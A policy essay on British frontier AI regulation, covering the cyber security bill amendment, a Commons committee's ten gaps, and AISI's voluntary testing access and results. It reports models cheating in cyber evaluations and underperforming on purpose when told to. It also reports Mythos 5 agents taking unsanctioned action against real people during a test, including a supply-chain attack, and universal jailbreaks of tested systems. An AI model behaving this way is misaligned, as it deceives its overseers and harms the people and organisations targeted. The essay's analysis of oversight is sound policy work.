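Within weeks Narayan had found a bill he could use, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords and aims to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. On 12 October he told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI cyberattacks and loss of control (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). He mentioned reporting near misses and properly investigating AI incidents. His statement followed a series of reports, described by Breese, that AI agents from American laboratories had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

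The government tabled its amendment a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the official purpose is to help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and consultation with industry would come later.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly. She thought it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. The powers would reach developers through their customers, because the law could treat a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model. Smith accepted that the risks were real, but she objected to the breadth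 of the powers and feared that they would slow British access to new models. She also objected that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which she expected to leave Monday 26 October as the only real chance to examine it.

She has a good point about scrutiny. After promising a law on frontier AI for more than two years, the government introduced its first substantial powers over developers as a late addition to a bill on another subject. But if the rest depends on secondary legislation, ministers will still have to consult before developers face detailed duties. Regulating developers through their customers could also leave a gap. No energy company is using a model that its developer is still testing privately, so it is unclear how the clause would apply to that model before release.

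The amendment is milder than an earlier proposal for the same bill. According to Computer Weekly, Sobel, with Control AI's support, tried to give the government a "kill switch" for data centres and computer systems, to be used if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. This would be a substantive power in the sense Casper and his co-authors use. The government's stated aim of investigating incidents is much closer to process regulation, which they thought a government could introduce while it was still learning.

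### Ten gaps

The most detailed parliamentary criticism came on 18 November from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had questioned Narayan in July under a shorter name. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praises AISI's work as "invaluable" and identifies ten gaps in the law and policy around it. Liam Byrne and his colleagues write that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

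Five of the gaps mainly concern information. Britain has no statutory power to access models, no independent verification of developers' safety claims, no requirement for evidence of safety before release and no mandatory incident reporting, and it gives whistleblowers too little protection. The 15 goals from 2025 cover most of these gaps in some form.

Another four gaps are harder to fill because they concern what developers may do. The government has not defined which harms are acceptable or where the thresholds lie. It has too few controls on how companies train models, contain them and use them internally before release. It cannot restrict or halt a model's deployment, and it lacks adequate safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights. The last of the ten gaps is inadequate liability and redress for people harmed by AI.

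The committee says scientists cannot settle how much understanding is enough. Decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with research to inform them. This seems right. AISI can estimate how much a model helps a novice, but it has no special authority to decide how much help the public should tolerate.

The MPs propose five approaches, which they think would work only in combination:

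- targeted laws and regulations for known risks;
- a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies;
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm;
- international cooperation and a convention on AI safety.

The committee also disputes the idea that regulation hinders growth. Using OECD estimates, it calculates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to Britain's output, but it argues that people and businesses will not adopt a technology they don't trust. The low end of the range would be nearer £12 billion. The claim about trust is plausible, though recent incidents could damage trust whatever British law said. The committee also concedes that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models, which limits what the domestic measures could achieve.

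Governments normally have two months to reply to a select committee, which gives ministers until mid-January 2027. Burnham's appearance before the Liaison Committee on 30 November is the closest they have come to an early reply. AI had become a more immediate problem for him by then. The Straits Times reports that he said there was evidence it had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the previous week. Two of his four principles, independent checks and prompt reporting of incidents, match gaps on the committee's list. But the day after Burnham's appearance, Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, remarked that "principles are not laws" and noted that the government had still not committed to new AI laws.

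In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) writes that Britain will need the United States and China to support the agreement Burnham wants from the G20. If ministers wait for that agreement before legislating at home, the timing of a British law will depend largely on those two countries.

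## What testing without legal powers has achieved

While Britain waits for a law, AISI works with whatever developers agree to give it. This arrangement can now be judged on more than three years of negotiations, tests and complaints.

### The terms of access

In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and each agreed to let his taskforce test new models before release. He announced this in June as "early or priority access". According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), officials had negotiated that phrase with the companies but not settled the technical details.

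The government first asked for the model weights, which would have let its researchers examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, they had spent millions protecting them from theft, and other governments would have wanted them too. Officials soon realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake. They also decided it was more important to keep the companies friendly than to press them and risk losing access altogether.

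AISI would therefore have to run its tests on the companies' own computers. Some researchers worried that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of AISI's tests or make testers identify themselves, and AISI agreed not to enter classified information. Its testers would ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one. That is plausible for general laboratory skills, but the test could miss knowledge that applies only to the dangerous virus.

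By spring 2024 the agreement seemed to be failing. Politico reported that AISI had been unable to test some models before their release. Drawing on recent press reports, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) said that three out of four major developers had not given the requested access. The House of Commons science committee asked the government which models AISI had tested before release, which it had been unable to access, and whether developers had changed anything as a result of the tests. It also asked ministers to name any developer that had refused access. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* says the magazine asked DSIT similar questions and got no response.

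Access then improved. By January 2025, TIME had named three models that AISI tested before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1. AISI published its work on the last two in November and December 2024, after the MPs' complaint. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, reported a research partnership with Google DeepMind that included shared data, and closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under wider agreements with the British government. Microsoft followed in May 2026. In July 2026, AISI described trying to defeat the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally, which an ordinary customer could not have done.

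Voluntary access has held up better than the 2024 reports suggested, at least among the companies that cooperate most. But the institute's publications index lists no post on models it requested and did not get, so refusals are harder for outsiders to count than successes.

### What the tests have measured

AISI's capacity has grown quickly. It hired 23 researchers in the few months before February 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. It had tested 16 models by November 2024 and more than 30 a year later.

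In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) released its first public overview of its test results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI graded cyber security tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year's experience. Two years later they completed half. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which usually needs more than ten years' experience.

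AISI has also had to revise its doubling time for the length of cyber tasks, the measure that Narayan later quoted to Parliament. The 2025 report put it at about eight months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months. Task length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. A minister who had planned legislation around the first estimate would have had much less time than expected.

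In biology, AISI ran the kind of study that a rule on dangerous help from AI would need. People without specialist training wrote plans for recovering a virus in a laboratory, some using frontier models and others using only the internet. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have, with an interval of 41% to 66%.

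This clear effect weakens the argument that nobody can measure uplift well enough to regulate it. But writing a plan is easier than carrying one out. AISI checked some of the models' plans in a real laboratory, and it reports that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but it gives no comparable figure for how much the model improved their chances.

AISI's work on safeguards may be more useful to legislators. In every system they tested, its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. One leading model took 10 minutes to jailbreak using a publicly known weakness, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new technique. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a "roughly 40-fold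 improvement", but the figure compares only two systems and covers only biological misuse, which developers guard against unusually well. Some other recent models could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find.

More capable models were not much harder to attack successfully. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The AI Security Institute concluded that the resources a company put into its defences mattered most. A law could require companies to put resources into defences without first defining how much capability is dangerous.

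Developers have also used AISI's findings. Beaumont writes that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, and that the institute's collaborations led to fixes. One benefit of working by agreement is that a company can fix a fault quickly without anyone having to prove that it broke a rule, but this depends on the company wanting to fix it.

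Irving told TIME that AISI refused to certify models as safe because the science was "not strong enough that we can confidently rule out all risks". He thought some of the experiments that would give more confidence could happen only inside the companies, at least with the access AISI then had. He said the institute would ask for model weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

AISI's later results support his caution. Two weeks spent improving the software around one model raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, so a less thorough test would have underestimated the model. The institute also confirmed that models can deliberately do badly when told to, though by December 2025 it had not caught one doing so unprompted. In July 2026 it reported cheating by models in all its cyber evaluations, which could inflate scores. It would therefore be unwise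 for a regulator to treat a reassuring result as permission to release a model, though an alarming result could still be a reason to act.

### Mythos Preview, from test to release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and within two weeks the AI Security Institute (AISI) had published its own assessment, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The assessment begins with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level exercises. No model had completed any of them before April 2025.

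Real attacks involve many such steps in sequence. AISI had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, starting with scouting. It estimated that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

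With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%, but even one complete takeover showed that the attack was possible. The simulation was easier than most real targets because it had no human defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. The model also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a month later a newer version solved "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6.

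AISI addressed its warning to the public and to organisations that might be attacked. It advised them to install security updates, restrict access to their systems and keep thorough logs, and referred them to a basic security scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency. The two bodies also published joint advice on using AI for defence, but none of this guidance was binding.

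Anthropic made the largest changes. It held the model back from general release and, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts, started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. It announced the programme before AISI published its results, and AISI had no power to order either step.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI point out that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. They may be right that Anthropic was too cautious. But the two companies, whose models showed similar ability in these tests, made different decisions about release, and each made its decision alone.

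Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, in June. During what the AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a routine cyber evaluation of the model, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which involves tampering with software that other people rely on. AISI disclosed the incident, investigated it and tightened the security of its tests, though it said in October that work remained. The incident showed that the model posed a danger and that a government laboratory can put the public at risk by testing such a model.

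In October ministers sought powers through the cyber security bill to investigate AI incidents. They did so six months after the Mythos Preview test and soon after reports of AI agents attacking government bodies, so the test was at most one of their reasons.

### Who sees the results

In its early years, AISI often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them. TIME reported that it cited security and intellectual property as reasons. Ilott and Leung also wrote that many results contained sensitive material. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes how the findings are used in regular dealings with AI companies, national security bodies and foreign partners.

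The case for withholding whether a company fixed a serious fault is weaker than the case for withholding a working jailbreak or the details of a biological weapons test, which there are good reasons not to publish. The 2025 report left most models unnamed, so readers could not tell which developers had the weak safeguards. AISI became more open in 2026, when it published assessments that named Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and the Chinese model Kimi K3.

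Members of Parliament had trouble even getting a meeting with AISI. In a letter of 7 September 2026 to its director, Henry de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked for one in July and heard nothing definite until that week, when AISI offered a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. He said the meeting was "central" to the committee's inquiry, and that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". De Zoete was new to the job and AISI had just changed departments, which may explain some of the delay. On 23 September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), replied to a later letter from Byrne about regulation. He said he looked forward to meeting in October but did not mention the complaint.

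The Ada Lovelace Institute had already asked whether evaluations influence the companies that receive them. Early in 2024 its researchers interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, evaluation firms, universities and civil society. The institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) reports their view that evaluations may not always change a company's practices or its decision to release a model. The experts also described ways to game the tests. A developer could train a model on the questions beforehand, choose evaluations it expected the model to pass, or alter the model afterwards so that the public received a different version from the one tested.

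In *Safety first?* the Ada Lovelace Institute compared this with medicines. Drug companies help to design the measures used in clinical trials, but the regulator, unlike AISI, sets the standard and can keep a product off the market. The comparison is good on who decides but weaker on what to measure, because a frontier model has no single use to test. The Ada Lovelace Institute makes this point itself, and wants AISI to work with existing regulators to test AI in particular settings.

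The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants AISI and those regulators to have the power to block unsafe releases. Yet two months later, when it ranked the possible uses of evaluations, it put deciding whether to allow a release last, behind gathering evidence for policy and investigating particular models or companies. It explains this apparent contradiction by arguing that developers have little reason to help improve the tests until a regulator can act on the results. That seems plausible, but in the meantime the regulator would have to make decisions using methods that supporters of that power consider immature. It would also cost more, since the Ada Lovelace Institute says an established safety regulator usually costs over £100 million a year, compared with AISI's budget of £66 million.

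### Would a law cost Britain its access?

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law on frontier AI in an interview on the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*. He feared that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for testing before release to become the norm. Reynolds opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, and said that no country could pass such a law on its own. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

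Reynolds was talking about whether Britain could get the models at all. Officials also feared that a new regulator could lead to AISI losing its early access to American systems, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. The officials' fear is more realistic under the present arrangement, because a company that stopped selling in Britain would give up a market of nearly 70 million people, but it could stop inviting AISI to test unreleased models and lose very little revenue. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, and those terms could include access for AISI.

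The European Union's AI Act offers some evidence on whether companies would leave. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess them for serious risks, and lets an EU office evaluate the models itself. These duties began in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the voluntary code that explains how to comply, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 in the EU within a week of the duties taking effect. Meta refused to sign. In 2024 it had also withheld image-handling models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, although that dispute was mainly about data protection.

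What Reynolds describes can happen even in a market more than six times the size of Britain's, but the leading developers did not leave Europe when the new duties took effect. This evidence is limited because the EU could not fine companies for breaking these rules until August 2026.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. The developers have not left, but this is weak evidence of how they would respond to a UK law, because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California and would find it far harder to leave than to delay a launch in London. There is better evidence on AISI's access. AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both appeared after SB 53 took effect, so reporting duties in California have evidently not stopped developers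 from cooperating with testers in the UK.

Neither law requires a government body to test every frontier model before release, and Reynolds rejected something closer to such a requirement. The European and Californian experience counts against the idea that any binding rule would keep the best models out of Britain, but it gives little guidance on what would happen if a country of Britain's size insisted on testing them first or claimed the right to block them.

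The risk to AISI's access would depend partly on how ministers designed the law. Its researchers need developers to speak frankly about faults, and a company might say less if what it disclosed could lead to a fine. But Irving told TIME that it was hard to avoid protecting relationships with the companies "in a purely voluntary regime", and legal powers would make AISI less dependent on those relationships.

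Ministers could keep AISI's testing separate from regulation. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. If that regulator were separate from AISI, Parliament could limit what AISI passed on to it. The stricter the limits, the more testing the regulator would have to do itself, and it would need to recruit from the same small group of experts as AISI.
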